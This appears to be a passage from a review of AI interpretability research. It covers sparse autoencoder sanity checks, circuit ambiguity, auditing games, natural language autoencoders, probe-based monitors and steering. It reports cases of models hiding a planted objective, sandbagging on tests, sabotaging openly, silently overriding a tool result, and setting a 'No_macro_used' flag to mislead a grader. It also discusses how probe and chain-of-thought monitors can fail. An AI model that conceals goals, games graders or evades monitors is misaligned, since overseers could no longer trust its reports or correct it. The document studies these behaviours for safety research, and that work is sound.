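The features' directions change, but the same few features are active, so an SAE can still find them. This is less certain for a whole transformer. In small simulations, random networks seemed to make their inputs even sparser, and Heap and colleagues do not determine which effect matters more.

To look for a difference that the scores did not show, they measured the entropy of each item's activation, which is how widely it was spread over different tokens. An item that responds only to "cat" has an entropy of 0 bits, while one that responds equally to eight tokens has 3 bits. Entropy rose from layer to layer in the trained models, which is consistent with later layers having more abstract features. It stayed lower in the random models, where most items responded to one or a few tokens.

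The overlap between trained and random networks isn't universal. In *Towards Monosemanticity*, the same kind of score clearly separated a trained one-layer model from a random one, and Heap and colleagues also found a gap in the smallest Pythia models. In a 2024 study of chess-playing models, Karvonen and colleagues found that SAEs recovered much more meaningful structure from trained networks than from random ones. Useful chess concepts, such as a knight attacking two pieces at once, may not be visible in single input tokens the way word meanings are.

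One could also argue that the SAEs explained the random networks correctly. A random transformer passes on information about which token it received, so the label "cat" on an SAE feature can be accurate. Heap and colleagues claim only that such a label is not evidence of learning, and they say explicitly that SAEs may capture more in trained models than in random ones.

### Sparse autoencoders with frozen parts

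Korznikov, Galichin and colleagues (2026), in *Sanity Checks for Sparse Autoencoders*, randomised parts of the SAE instead of the language model. They kept either the encoder or the decoder fixed at its random starting values. In a third version, with a "soft-frozen" decoder, each decoder direction could change but had to keep a cosine similarity of at least 0.8 with its random starting direction.

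They compared these baselines with ordinary SAEs on Gemma 2 2B and Llama 3 8B. In the interpretability test, a language model used an item's description to judge which texts activate it. The fully trained SAE scored 0.90 and the soft-frozen one 0.87. The table shows three other measures for one SAE design in layer 12 of Gemma:

| SAE | Variance explained | Probing with one item | Causal editing |
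|---|---|---|---|
| Fully trained | 0.85 | 0.72 | 0.72 |
| Soft-frozen decoder | 0.79 | 0.66 | 0.73 |
| Frozen decoder | 0.57 | 0.69 | 0.55 |
| Frozen encoder | 0.48 | 0.64 | 0.64 |

The probing test picks the single item that best predicts a concept, such as the sentiment of a review, where guessing scores 0.50. Since the dictionary has 73,728 items, some will predict the concept well by luck. In the editing test, researchers replace some of the items' values for "Paris" with those for "Tokyo". The model should then place Paris in Japan but still say that its people speak French. The researchers use training to choose which items to replace, which helps even a poor dictionary do somewhat better.

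The near-ties of 0.69 against 0.72 and 0.73 against 0.72 come from different baselines, and no single baseline matched the trained SAE on everything. In tests across models, layers and designs, the trained SAE was significantly better in 21 of 30 comparisons on probing and 20 of 30 on editing, though often by a small margin.

Directions in the soft-frozen decoder can also move further from their random starts than the name suggests. A direction of length 1 can combine 0.8 of its random start with 0.6 of a learned direction at right angles to it, because 0.8² + 0.6² = 1. Korznikov and colleagues calculate that there is practically no chance of any given true feature lying within the allowed range around the random starts. But a direction can still have a similarity of 0.6 with a true feature, which may be enough to influence the output. When they raised the minimum similarity to the random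 start from 0.8 to 0.95, which leaves room for only 0.31 of a learned direction, the editing score fell from 0.73 to 0.68 and the probing score from 0.66 to 0.64. Learned directions therefore contribute little to these two scores.

The interpretability result is weaker evidence against SAEs, because an item's description depends on when the item is active. The encoder determines this, and a soft-frozen SAE's encoder trains freely. With a frozen encoder, only about 30% of items scored above 0.7. Since all these SAEs take their input from a trained language model, even random directions can pick up structure that the model has learned. Korznikov and colleagues present their results as a criticism of the tests, not of SAEs in general. They recommend that anyone proposing a new design report how far it beats the frozen baselines on each measure.

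### Recovering known features

Nobody knows the true features of a language model, so Korznikov and colleagues also built artificial activations from 3,200 known feature directions in 100 dimensions, with about 20 active at a time. They gave each SAE the right dictionary size and number of active items. When some features were much more common than others, as in real models, all four SAE designs explained about 71% of the variance. Three recovered only 7 to 9% of the true features, almost all of them among the most common, and the fourth, TopK, recovered 43%.

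When all features were equally common, TopK recovered 99.9% of the 3,200 features, while a closely related design recovered only 3 and still explained about 67% of the variance. Good reconstruction therefore doesn't show that a design has recovered the features. TopK's advantage did not carry over to real activations, where its frozen versions again performed almost as well as the trained one.

This test is hard because so many directions in so few dimensions overlap heavily. With 20 features active at full strength, the overlaps typically add an error of about 0.45 to the reading of any one feature, far more than they would in thousands of dimensions. The percentages may not apply to large models, but the gap between reconstruction and recovery also appeared on a separate benchmark with more realistic correlations between features.

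Huang, Jiang and colleagues (2026), in *Active Budget Can Kill Sensitivity*, found a related conflict in GPT-2. They paraphrased texts and checked whether the same dictionary items stayed active. When they raised the number of items a TopK SAE may use from 32 to 128, reconstruction improved, but the chance that a rare item stayed active after a paraphrase fell from about 65% to 50%. Most of the items that dropped out had only just ranked high enough to be selected. A training objective that keeps such items ranked above their competitors raised the rate at which items stayed active by about 9 percentage points.

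### Many circuits for one small network

Even a faithful circuit may be one of many. Méloux, Portet and colleagues (2025), in *Everything, Everywhere, All at Once*, studied networks small enough to check every candidate. One had two hidden layers of three neurons each and computed XOR, which is 1 when exactly one of two inputs is 1. There are several ways to compute it, for example

(a or b) and not (a and b)

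(a and not b) or (b and not a)

The two formulas always give the same answer, but their intermediate steps differ. When Méloux and colleagues tested two candidate algorithms with interchange interventions, both achieved perfect accuracy in the same network, each at several locations. When they instead looked for circuits first and then interpreted them, they found many circuits that reproduced the network's output without error, and several consistent interpretations of each.

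Two explanations can both be right if they answer different questions or describe a system at different levels of detail. Méloux and colleagues ruled this out by fixing both the behaviour and the kind of explanation, so their candidate explanations conflict. One response they consider is that researchers who only want to predict or control a network may not need a unique explanation. The other is that researchers who want to understand it need stricter criteria, or several kinds of evidence that support the same account.

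These networks are tiny, and XOR has only four possible inputs, so there are few chances to expose a wrong explanation. Researchers can test a language model on far more prompts, but the model also has far more possible circuits, and nobody can list them all to see how many would pass the tests.

### Fitting an algorithm to a random network

To test whether a network implements an algorithm, researchers need a map between the network's activations and the algorithm's variables. In *The Non-Linear Representation Dilemma*, Sutter, Minder and colleagues (2025) proved that if this map can be arbitrarily complex, any network can be matched perfectly to any algorithm under fairly weak assumptions. For example, different inputs must produce different activations, and each possible output must result from at least one activation.

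For example, suppose the proposed algorithm adds a, b and c by first computing S = a + b, and the network has random weights. Because every input has its own activation, a flexible map can work like a lookup table and assign S = 9 to the activation for (4, 5, 9). When the researcher puts this value into the run on (1, 2, 3), the map can select an activation that makes the later layers output 12, as the algorithm predicts, even though the network never added anything.

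Sutter and colleagues reached 100% interchange intervention accuracy on randomly initialised language models for the task with John and Mary. They also found near-perfect maps for the smallest Pythia models, which can't do the task even after training.

The theorem fails for linear maps, so their result does not undermine tests that use them. But a linear test assumes that the network represents the variables linearly, and there is evidence that some features are not linear. Allowing more complex maps would include those features but might make the test trivial, and Sutter and colleagues know of no principled way to choose how much complexity to allow. However, as training progressed, simpler maps were enough for a perfect score. If a trained network needs a much simpler map than a random network does, that difference is evidence of something the trained network has learned.

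### Too little data or too many pathways

*The Dead Salmons of AI Interpretability* traces many of these failures to two sources of ambiguity. The first is what it calls underspecification, where several explanations fit the same data. Suppose the data contain only two inputs, (0, 0) and (1, 1), for which a model outputs 0 and 1. The formulas x₁, x₂ and x₁ · x₂ all fit. Testing the model at (1, 0) and (0, 1) would distinguish them, but collecting more data at (0, 0) and (1, 1) would not.

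Heat maps, probes and SAEs are most vulnerable to this problem. The usual remedy is to allow only simple explanations, such as linear probes, which leaves fewer candidates but can exclude the correct one. In the example, a rule against multiplication would exclude x₁ · x₂ even if the model multiplies its inputs, and it would leave x₁ and x₂ tied. Researchers should report such a restriction as an assumption.

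Overdetermination mainly affects ablation, patching and circuit discovery. It occurs when several internal pathways are each enough to produce the behaviour. Suppose two neurons, A and B, both copy an input X that is 0 or 1, and the output is

Y = A or B

As with the two branches in the example of an incomplete circuit, either neuron, A or B, is enough alone for a faithful circuit. Preferring the smallest circuit doesn't help choose between them, because the two circuits are the same size and A and B play identical roles.

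Intervening on a single neuron can distinguish these circuits. If X is 0 and a researcher sets A to 1, the model outputs 1, but the circuit with only B wrongly predicts 0. Setting B to 1 rules out the circuit with only A in the same way, and only the circuit with both neurons passes every test. For explanations that aim to match the network exactly, adding tests like these can only shorten the list of candidates. In a large network, it is hard to know which interventions will separate the candidates, since one pathway may take over only in certain contexts.

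Defenders of mechanistic interpretability can reply that a network implements one particular algorithm, whether or not current tests can identify it. This view is compatible with the argument for better statistics, because finding the true algorithm still requires evidence that rules out the others.

### Null models and uncertainty

A random network is one example of a null model, a system that keeps some properties of the original but lacks the mechanism in question. Randomising only the layers after the embeddings shows what those layers add, while comparing the model with a partly trained version can show what later training added. Randomly rotating the activations or shuffling the labels takes little computation, so researchers can use these controls on large models too.

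*The Dead Salmons of AI Interpretability* also recommends repeating an analysis with different data samples and random seeds, and reporting how much the result varies. When several explanations fit, researchers should report all of them. For the network with A and B, tests of the output alone would justify saying only that either pathway is enough. These rules are for claims about a network, and exploratory work meant to suggest hypotheses need not follow them.

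Using a random network as a null model doesn't correct for a badly chosen measure. For example, if a score mostly reflects which tokens are in the text, a significant difference from the random network may still provide little evidence about the feature a researcher has named.

### Circuits with a stability guarantee

Circuits also vary with the examples that researchers use to find them. Anani, Lorenz and colleagues (2026), in *Certified Circuits*, developed a way to guarantee that a part's place in the circuit survives small changes to the dataset. It works with any method for finding circuits:

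1. Delete each example from the dataset with a fixed probability q.
2. Find a circuit with the remaining examples.
3. Repeat this many times and count how often each neuron or connection appears.
4. Keep the parts that appear in more than a share τ of the circuits, exclude those that are absent from more than a share τ, and leave the rest undecided.

The decisions about kept and excluded parts then hold, with high statistical confidence, for every dataset that differs from the original by at most r additions, deletions or substitutions:

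r = log(1.5 − τ) / log(q), rounded down

With q = 0.9 and τ = 0.95, r is 5. If someone replaces five examples, the chance that a random deletion removes all five is 0.9⁵, or about 59%, and the replacement then makes no difference. The share of votes for a part can therefore fall by at most 41 percentage points, from 95% to 54%, which is still a majority. However, each circuit is based on only about a tenth of the examples.

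Leaving out the undecided parts also made the circuits smaller and often more accurate. In image classifiers, certified circuits were up to 56% more accurate than ordinary ones on unusual kinds of pictures, with up to 41% fewer neurons. In GPT-2, they had up to 80% fewer connections at equal or higher accuracy, including on the task with John and Mary. The circuit for African crocodiles kept neurons for teeth and dropped one for birds, which presumably appear in some of the photographs by coincidence.

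A stable method can still be wrong. In the network with A and B, a method that always returned only A would be stable but miss half the mechanism. The guarantee also holds only when a few examples change. If nearly every wolf in the dataset stands in snow, replacing five pictures won't remove the snow neurons from the circuit for wolves.

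## Finding hidden faults in a model

An explanation can depend on what a network has learned and still not help anyone find the network's faults. To test whether a tool helps, researchers plant a fault in a model and give the model to investigators who don't know what the fault is. Because the researchers know the fault, they can count how often each tool leads investigators to it.

### Shortcuts and trojans in image classifiers

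In *Post hoc Explanations may be Ineffective for Detecting Unknown Spurious Correlation*, Adebayo, Muelly and colleagues (2022) trained classifiers to rely on shortcuts. For one classifier, which estimated age from hand X-rays, they pasted a hospital tag onto every training picture from the youngest group. Others learned to rely on a pattern of stripes or a blurred background. To confirm that a model used its shortcut, they added the shortcut to pictures the model had placed in other classes and counted how many moved to the class linked to the shortcut. They treated a model as faulty if more than 85% moved, and as normal only if fewer than 10% moved for each of the three shortcuts.

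Heat maps could confirm that a faulty model relied on the tag or the stripes when the picture contained them and the user knew what to look for. They were less reliable for the blur. An engineer who doesn't suspect a tag may examine only pictures without one, and on those pictures the heat maps did not clearly distinguish faulty models from normal ones. The maps also gave false alarms, making a normal model appear to rely on a shortcut it ignored.

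Adebayo and colleagues asked 200 people, about half of whom had trained a model before, whether they would recommend a dog breed classifier for use. Participants saw SmoothGrad heat maps, TCAV scores for named concepts, or the training pictures that most influenced the answer, while a control group saw only the model's predictions. None of the explanations helped people detect a faulty model unless they had been warned about possible shortcuts. Even then, only TCAV helped, and only with visible shortcuts.

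These results are consistent with the earlier success on horse photographs, where the copyright tag was visible in the pictures the researchers inspected. *Explainer Divergence Scores (EDS)* (2022), however, argues that some types of explanation may reveal a shortcut that the user doesn't already suspect. It also proposes a measure that applies to every type of explanation.

A trojan is a hidden behaviour that is trained into a model and appears only in response to a particular trigger. In *Red Teaming Deep Neural Networks with Feature Synthesis Tools*, Casper and colleagues (2023) planted 12 trojans of three types in image classifiers and tested 16 attribution tools on them. The tools often failed to reveal the trojan even when given images containing the trigger, and a real investigator would probably not have such images. The researchers argue that methods tied to a particular dataset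 are poorly suited to finding unknown faults. They therefore also tested seven feature-synthesis methods, which generate new images from the network and so can look for a trigger without an example of it.

### A language model with a hidden objective

In 2025, Samuel Marks and colleagues ran an auditing game in which teams investigated a language model with a hidden objective. *Natural Language Autoencoders Produce Unsupervised Explanations of LLM Activations* (Fraser-Taliente, Kantamneni et al., 2026) describes how this model, a version of Claude Haiku 3.5, acquired its objective. Its training data included invented documents about a study of reward models, which score a language model's answers during training. According to these documents, all reward models share 52 biases, such as a preference for recipes with chocolate and a dislike of advice to see a doctor. Further training taught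 the model to exploit 47 of the biases and to conceal this. To win, teams had to identify the objective behind all the odd behaviours, not just individual behaviours.

*AuditBench* (Sheshadri, Ewart and colleagues, 2026) reports that three of the four human teams succeeded. People can't play the same game twice, so Anthropic later built an AI agent to play it repeatedly. Anthropic's *Building and evaluating alignment auditing agents* reports that the agent could chat with the model, search its training data and use interpretability tools. It won 13% of the time. In single runs, the agent tended to fixate on an early hypothesis, and pooling the findings of many runs raised the rate to 42%. The agent may do worse on other models, because its developers had also used this game to improve it.

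Anthropic considered both the interpretability tools and the data search essential to winning. However, Fraser-Taliente and colleagues note that the agents could succeed with an SAE trained on the model's own training data but failed with one trained on text without the invented documents. The SAE may have worked partly as a complicated way to search the training data. If so, the early wins provide little evidence about whether an investigator could find the objective from the model's internals alone.

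### How a natural language autoencoder works

Fraser-Taliente and colleagues developed natural language autoencoders, or NLAs, at Anthropic in order to read activations as ordinary text. An NLA consists of two language models. The verbalizer receives an activation h and writes a description of it. The reconstructor receives only the description and tries to rebuild the activation. Training minimises

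loss = average of ‖h − reconstructor(verbalizer(h))‖²

Unlike the items in an SAE's dictionary, the descriptions don't need labels.

The verbalizer starts as a copy of the model under study. The researchers prompt it to describe an activation, which they insert in place of one token's embedding. Without further training, the copy writes nonsense, so they first train both the verbalizer and the reconstructor on summaries that another model, Claude Opus 4.5, wrote of the text leading up to each activation. They then use reinforcement learning to reward the verbalizer for descriptions that the reconstructor can turn back into the right activation, while training the reconstructor to do this more accurately.

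The usual measure of quality is

share of variance explained = 1 − loss / (average squared distance of activations from their mean)

If that average squared distance is 0.5 and the loss is 0.15, the share is 0.7. The share was about 0.3 to 0.4 after the first stage of training and reached 0.6 to 0.8 in the finished NLAs.

The loss doesn't require the text to be true or even readable, so training could produce a private code between the two parts. To check for one, Fraser-Taliente and colleagues paraphrased the descriptions, reordered their points and translated them into French. The reconstructions became only slightly worse, so they depend mostly on the ordinary meaning of the text.

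Researchers can also use the reconstructor to test a description by editing it. Claude Opus 4.6 completes the couplet about the carrot with "rabbit", and the description at the end of the first line already mentions rabbits. The researchers changed "rabbit" to "mouse" in the description, edited related words to match, and turned both versions into activations. They then added the difference to the model's own activation. This steered the rhyme to "mouse" or "house" about half the time, though some of the lines were odd.

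### The same game without the training data

Fraser-Taliente and colleagues repeated the auditing game with an agent based on Claude Sonnet 4.6 to see whether an NLA could reveal the hidden objective. They trained the NLA and a new SAE on general text that did not include the invented documents. Anthropic's *Natural Language Autoencoders* (2026) reports that the agent found the objective in 12 to 15% of runs when it had the NLA but no access to the model's training data. Without the NLA, it succeeded in fewer than 3% of runs, even with other interpretability tools.

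In a typical successful run, the agent got the model to put chocolate in a recipe, then applied the NLA to the answer. Some of the NLA's descriptions linked the chocolate to known biases of reward models. The SAE had a feature for chocolate in recipes but none that connected chocolate to reward models.

This is the clearest planted-fault result in favour of internal access, but several choices helped the NLA:

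- Its verbalizer began as a copy of the target model, so its weights already held what the target had learned from the invented documents. An auditor with a model's weights can do the same, but the SAE had no such head start.
- The researchers applied both tools to a layer where earlier work had found a feature for reward model biases. NLAs trained on a later layer mentioned individual biases but not reward models. An investigator of an unfamiliar model would not know which layer to choose.
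- They also changed the grading rules to give more credit for evidence from the model's internals, because they thought the old rules undervalued it.

Even with these advantages, the agent failed in at least 85% of runs. This result can't be compared with the 13% from 2025 because the investigating model and its software were different.

Whether the NLA helped depended on which training data the agent could search. When the agent could search only the text from the first stage of training, which contained the invented documents, it usually found them quickly, and the NLA did not help. When it could search the data from all stages, it mostly looked in the later ones, where the documents were not, and the NLA raised its success rate.

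### Faults that nobody planted

NLAs have also helped explain real faults. An early version of Claude Opus 4.6 sometimes answered English questions in another language. In one conversation, it switched to Russian after the user mentioned vodka. The NLA's descriptions already referred to Russian before that word, and the model still switched when the researchers replaced "vodka" with "champagne". The descriptions suggested that the model had fixated on the user's supposed native language. This led the researchers to faulty training examples in which the question had been translated into English but the answer had not.

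In another case, the model used a calculation tool that the researchers had rigged to return 492 instead of 491. The model reported 491 and did not mention the discrepancy. The NLA suggested that the model had worked out the answer before calling the tool, and an attribution graph supported this.

A third case has less independent support. Claude Mythos Preview was told not to use macros in a task, but it used one and added a variable named "No_macro_used" with the value "True". The NLA's output described this as a way to mislead a grader, although the model had written nothing about a grader. Bazzani and Mossing (2026) report in *Evaluating and Improving Natural Language Autoencoders* that researchers found similar cases during the training of Claude Opus 4.8.

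NLAs also suggest that models often recognise tests without saying so. Anthropic reports that the descriptions showed signs of this on 26% of problems from SWE-bench Verified, a coding test, but in less than 1% of ordinary conversations. The researchers sampled 50 tokens from each transcript and counted the transcript if at least one description mentioned a test, so the percentages help compare situations but don't measure how strongly the model believes it is in a test. On a test of whether the model would resort to blackmail, this method flagged fewer transcripts than the model's own written remarks did.

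### Fluent but wrong descriptions

An NLA's description can be fluent but partly false. For a text about Korean historical records, one NLA named a chronicle that the text never mentioned. Fraser-Taliente and colleagues found that descriptions of a text's general theme were right more often than names and quotations, and that a claim was more likely to be true if it recurred at several tokens. Removing a true claim usually damaged the reconstruction more than removing a false one, but the difference was too noisy for checking single claims. These findings all concern claims about the text, which are much easier to verify than a claim that the model "suspects a test".

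A good reconstruction shows that a description fits its activation better than it fits others, but some statements in the description may still be false. *On the Monitorability of Natural Language Autoencoders* (2026) tests this on 40 conversations, with eight rival descriptions for each. A monitor model ranked the true description above descriptions of other activations in all 320 comparisons. When the rivals were fluent versions of the true description with one, two or four false claims, it ranked the true one higher only 56 to 64% of the time, against 50% for guessing. Even so, reconstruction is still the main criterion that users of natural language autoencoders apply, according to *Train the Model, Not the Reader* (2026).

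It isn't clear whether more training makes the problem worse. In the Claude models, the rate of false claims stayed about the same throughout training. Lek, Xia and colleagues (2026) found in *Understanding Confabulation and Rethinking Reconstruction in Activation Explanations* that unsupported claims increased during training in NLAs for three other model families. They slowed the increase by training the verbalizer with a model of all the activations that could fit a description, instead of a single best guess.

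Bazzani and Mossing reduced false claims in another way, by rewarding claims that a language model could verify and penalizing those it could refute. They did this only briefly at the end of training, because longer use made the descriptions vague. They also found that after the early stages of training, descriptions became less likely to reveal how a model was solving a mathematics problem, even though the reconstructions kept improving.

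### AuditBench

A single planted objective can't show which tools work in general, so Sheshadri and colleagues built 56 faulty models from Llama 3.3 70B. Each has one of 14 hidden behaviours, such as flattering users or inventing citations. The researchers instilled each behaviour with example conversations in some models and with documents describing it in others, then used a weaker or stronger form of training to stop the model from disclosing the behaviour. An agent based on Claude Haiku 4.5 investigated each model 16 times with each tool. It could make ten guesses per run and succeeded if any was right.

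| Tool in addition to ordinary chat | Uses internals | Success rate |
|---|---|---|
| None | no | 35.5% |
| Continuing raw text, with prompts from a helper model | no | 58.0% |
| Writing the user's messages, with prompts from a helper model | no | 53.2% |
| Continuing an answer that someone else began, with prompts from a helper model | no | 51.6% |
| The same three methods without the helper | no | 34.5–35.0% |
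| Summaries of automated test conversations | no | 30.9% |
| Adding a vector meant to make the model honest | yes | 22.3% |

Tools that used a model's internals helped most on models that had learned their behaviour from documents and had the weaker training against confession. On these models, five such tools raised the average success rate from 40.2% to 46.9%. On models with the stronger training against confession, they lowered it by 3.5 to 3.8 percentage points. SAEs and the logit lens helped little on any type of model.

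An SAE did, however, make a large difference for one model, which had a hidden bias against AI regulation. The agent found the bias in only 1 of 16 runs with chat alone, but in 8 of 16 with the SAE, which showed features for regulation and criticism of government and so prompted the agent to ask about AI policy. Two of the methods that used only outputs succeeded in 15 of 16 runs. No internal tool helped with a model that praised only Anthropic's researchers. When the agent had that model write the user's messages, with help from the second model, the invented users claimed to work at Anthropic, and the agent found the bias in 14 or 15 of 16 runs.

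This comparison doesn't isolate the value of internal access. The three best methods had a helper model that wrote varied prompts and could follow hints from the agent. Without the helper, they did no better than ordinary chat. The SAE and logit lens tools used activations from 50 fixed, general prompts, so these tools might also have done better with prompts aimed at whatever the agent currently suspected.

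The agent also used some evidence poorly. One model cheated on programming tasks by writing programs that worked only for the test cases. An SAE showed features for the input and output formats of programming contests, but the agent asked general questions about coding and missed the cheating.

### Planted rules and gradient attribution

A tool can also seem useful when questioning the model would have worked just as well. In *Pando*, Zhong, Muhamed and colleagues (2026) call this the elicitation confounder. To control for it, they trained 720 copies of Google's Gemma 2 2B to make yes-or-no decisions by hidden rules. Each input had ten fields, such as the colour and price of a car, and each rule used one to four of them. Some models learned to explain their rule correctly, some to describe a false rule, and some to give no explanation.

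An agent saw ten decisions by a model and the output of one tool, and had to predict the model's other decisions. The table shows the percentage the agent predicted correctly for each type of explanation the model had learned to give.

| Additional information | None | Correct | False |
|---|---|---|---|
| Nothing | 75.0 | 73.0 | 75.0 |
| The model's own explanation | 76.4 | 81.8 | 73.1 |
| Gradient attribution | 77.9 | 75.8 | 77.6 |
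| RelP attribution | 79.7 | 79.4 | 78.7 |
| Logit lens | 74.6 | 72.8 | 75.5 |
| SAE features | 74.9 | 72.0 | 74.9 |
| Circuit tracing | 73.3 | 70.7 | 75.5 |

When the model explained itself correctly, asking it worked best. Otherwise, only the two attribution methods helped consistently. RelP helped the agent identify the right fields more than it helped with the decisions. For models without explanations, the agent's score for naming the right fields rose from 61.6 to 78.4 out of 100 with RelP, but the agent still had trouble working out exact thresholds.

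Zhong and colleagues examined why the other tools failed. Whether a field belonged to the rule accounted for about 56% of the variation in scores from RelP and 19% for gradients, but at most about 2% for the logit lens and the SAEs. Logit lens scores, for example, varied mostly with the field the lens was applied to.

This test favours input attribution because the hidden rules are about which inputs matter. The SAEs and transcoders came from an existing collection for Gemma, so they may also have lacked features for rules the researchers added later. Still, someone auditing a newly trained model with ready-made tools would face the same problem.

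The researchers also proved a limit on what any internal tool can add:

gain in accuracy ≤ √(I / 2)

Here I is the information, in nats, that the tool's output adds about the model's decision when the investigator already has the examples and the model's explanation. If the tool adds 0.02 nats, accuracy can rise by at most 10 percentage points. If the explanation already reveals the whole rule, I is zero and no tool can help.

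The same reasoning applies to some results with NLAs. Bazzani and Mossing found that Qwen3-8B was better at identifying a writer's native language from descriptions of its own activations than from the essay itself. Claude Opus 4.8 did much better than Qwen from the essay alone. An investigator with a stronger model might therefore get this information without access to the weaker model's internals.

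### Concealed and open sabotage

Internal access should be most useful when a model hides its fault well. Taylor, Black and colleagues tested this in *Auditing Games for Sandbagging* (2025) with five models, some of which deliberately underperformed on tests. Investigators who could question the models and probe them for deception classified only one of the five correctly. Probes were more useful than questioning, but they raised false alarms on harmless models that had been given odd habits. When the investigators could also train the models, they classified two of the five correctly. Training on a single correct answer restored the hidden ability, but it sometimes also improved an honest model.

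When a model's fault is overt, observing the model's behaviour can be enough to find it. Treutlein, Bowman and colleagues (2026), in *Pre-deployment auditing can catch an overt saboteur*, trained three models to sabotage Anthropic's work openly. A researcher read reports and transcripts from an automated agent's tests of these models and two harmless ones, and correctly classified all five within two hours. The agent alone exposed only one of the three saboteurs, because its overall report left out the clearest evidence against the other two.

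### Predicting ordinary mistakes

Most planted faults come from a short period of extra training on one narrow behaviour, which may make them easier to find than natural ones. Karvonen, Ong and colleagues (2026), in *Would this change your answer?*, therefore studied mistakes that models make without such training. For example, in 26 of 30 answers, Gemma 3 27B gave the wrong range for a function with parameters named "max" and "min". When the researchers renamed the parameters "a" and "b", the model made the mistake in only 1 of 30.

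An agent based on Claude Opus 4.8 had to predict whether such edits would change a model's behaviour. In some trials it saw only the conversation, and in others it could also use an NLA, an SAE or an activation oracle (a language model trained to answer questions about activations). None of the tools improved its predictions, although all three had helped in earlier tests with planted faults. Results were similar with GPT-5.5 or Gemini 3.1 Pro as the agent.

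The tools sometimes revealed useful information, but they misled the agent about as often. Their outputs usually included both the part of the prompt that mattered and the behaviour, but not that the first caused the second. When an edit changed the behaviour, the NLA's descriptions stated the cause explicitly in only 0.6% of cases. Karvonen and colleagues allowed the tools only to read activations, because an agent that could alter the prompt or the activations could come close to running the experiment it had to predict. Their result therefore does not cover activation patching, and they did not test gradient attribution.

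## Monitoring and changing behaviour through internal activations

A company that runs a language model for millions of people needs to detect dangerous requests and answers and to change the model's behaviour. Internal activations can help with both. A probe on the residual stream produces a warning score while the model runs, and adding a vector to the stream changes what the model writes. A heat map over the prompt shows which words influenced the answer, but a person or another program still has to judge whether the answer is dangerous.

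The main advantage of internal methods over post-hoc ones is that they can give access to properties that don't correspond to any part of the input, such as whether the model represents the conversation as a test. *Aligning AI Through Internal Understanding* (Sengupta, Seth and Sankarapu, 2025) draws a different distinction. It calls LIME and SHAP correlational and mechanistic methods causal, and argues that causal methods can expose failures that behavioural tests miss. This distinction is too sharp, because occlusion, a post-hoc method, is a causal experiment that changes an input and measures the result, while a probe, an internal method, only detects a correlation.

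### Probes and sparse autoencoders as detectors

In March 2025, Smith, Rajamanoharan and colleagues at Google DeepMind compared two kinds of detector for requests from users who intend harm. One was a linear probe, which uses every number in the activation, and the other used only one or a few dictionary items from a sparse autoencoder (SAE). They expected the SAE detector to do better on unfamiliar prompts, because a detector limited to a handful of meaningful concepts should be less likely to rely on accidental patterns.

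They trained the detectors on about 4,000 prompts, using activations from one layer of Gemma 2 9B. They then tested the detectors on 3,850 prompts from other sources, including harmful requests that looked harmless and harmless ones that looked harmful. Their measure, AUROC, is the probability that a randomly chosen harmful prompt gets a higher score than a randomly chosen harmless one, so guessing gives 0.5.

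The linear probe scored 1.0 on familiar kinds of prompt and 0.999 on unfamiliar ones. No single SAE feature could separate even the training prompts. A combination of about 20 features could, and it also worked on new prompts of the same kind, but it did clearly worse on unfamiliar kinds. Training the SAE further on chat data closed only about half the gap with the linear probe.

Part of the reason is that the SAE loses information. When Smith and colleagues trained a linear probe on the SAE's reconstruction instead of the original activation, the score fell by less than 0.003 on familiar prompts and by 0.04 to 0.05 on unfamiliar ones. Another reason may be that the model has no single concept of harmful intent and the probe combines many weaker signals. In that case the SAE might be working as designed but still be poorly suited to detecting harmful intent.

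The SAE did help expose flaws in the data. In an early version of the experiment, one of the SAE features that best separated the two sets of prompts responded to question marks, because only the harmless set contained questions. The researchers removed such differences before training the final detectors, so the SAE contributed to the linear probe's score. They add that Kantamneni and colleagues found similar flaws without an SAE, by reading the texts that a linear probe responded to most strongly.

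Most other comparisons had similar results. Kantamneni and colleagues tested many datasets and found that SAE-based probes rarely outperformed other methods, and mainly when the labels were very unreliable. *Takeaways From Our Recent Work on SAE Probing* describes how promising results for SAEs repeatedly disappeared once the researchers found a strong, simple method to compare them with. Bricken and colleagues, however, found a slight advantage for SAEs in detecting biological misuse.

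### Probes in running systems

A monitor that checks every token has to add little computation, and a probe reuses activations that the model computes anyway. For a residual stream with 4,096 dimensions, a linear probe needs about 8,000 arithmetic operations per token, compared with roughly 16 billion for a model with 8 billion parameters.

In a companion piece to its December 2025 strategy statement, Google DeepMind's interpretability team recommends probes as the first layer of a hierarchy of monitors. It cites work by Cunningham and colleagues as evidence that activation-based monitors detect misuse of frontier models well. It also cites hallucination probes that improved when researchers built a dedicated dataset. The evidence on deception is more limited. The team calls one study a nice proof of concept and warns that simple approaches run into conceptual problems.

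A probe with high test scores can still give mostly false warnings if harmful requests are rare. Suppose one request in 10,000 is harmful, and a probe catches 99% of the harmful requests and wrongly flags 1% of the others. Out of a million requests, it flags 99 harmful ones and about 10,000 harmless ones, so only about 1% of its warnings are correct. The probe is still useful if a slower and more accurate monitor checks whatever it flags, since that monitor then processes only about 1% of the traffic.

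Anthropic's *Interpretability team priorities update* (Lindsey, December 2026) also describes it as increasingly urgent to improve, evaluate and deploy monitors that inspect activations.

### When written reasoning becomes less informative

The main alternative to a probe is to read the model's chain of thought, the text it writes while working on a problem. In 2025, Google DeepMind's team considered this method surprisingly helpful, especially for the most complex tasks, but fragile. A change in training could accidentally influence the text and make it less revealing. Models that pass vectors instead of words between reasoning steps would leave no chain of thought to read.

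By December 2026, there were signs of such a decline. Lindsey reports that Claude Mythos 5.2 is much better than earlier Claude models at solving problems without writing out its reasoning. Lindsey also reports that OpenAI has found GPT-6 Astra's written reasoning harder to monitor than that of its earlier model GPT-5.6 Sol. If a model can do more of its reasoning without writing it out, finding nothing suspicious in its text is weaker evidence that nothing is wrong, though neither finding means that the models are hiding something. According to Mathur's *Anthropic pushes next AI model to January*, Anthropic is now assessing how significant algorithmic advances affect monitorability before it uses them in training.

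An internal monitor can be worth adding even if it is less accurate than a monitor that reads the text. Suppose a text monitor misses 10% of bad actions and a probe misses 20%. If their misses are independent, both miss the same action 2% of the time. If the probe misses everything that the text monitor misses, adding it catches no additional bad actions, so researchers need to measure the overlap as well as the two error rates.

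### How steering works

Steering changes a model's behaviour by adding a vector to its activations while it runs:

h′ = h + α · v

Steering adds αv to h, where h is the residual stream at some layer and token, v is a direction of length 1 for a concept, and α sets the size of the change. With h = (3, 4) and v = (0.6, 0.8), the concept's strength h · v is 5. Setting α to 5 changes the activation to (6, 8) and doubles the concept's strength to 10. A negative α suppresses the concept.

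The direction can come from an SAE's dictionary, as it did when Anthropic made Claude talk about the Golden Gate Bridge, or from a linear probe. A simpler method, difference-in-means, uses two sets of texts:

v = mean activation on texts with the concept − mean activation on texts without it

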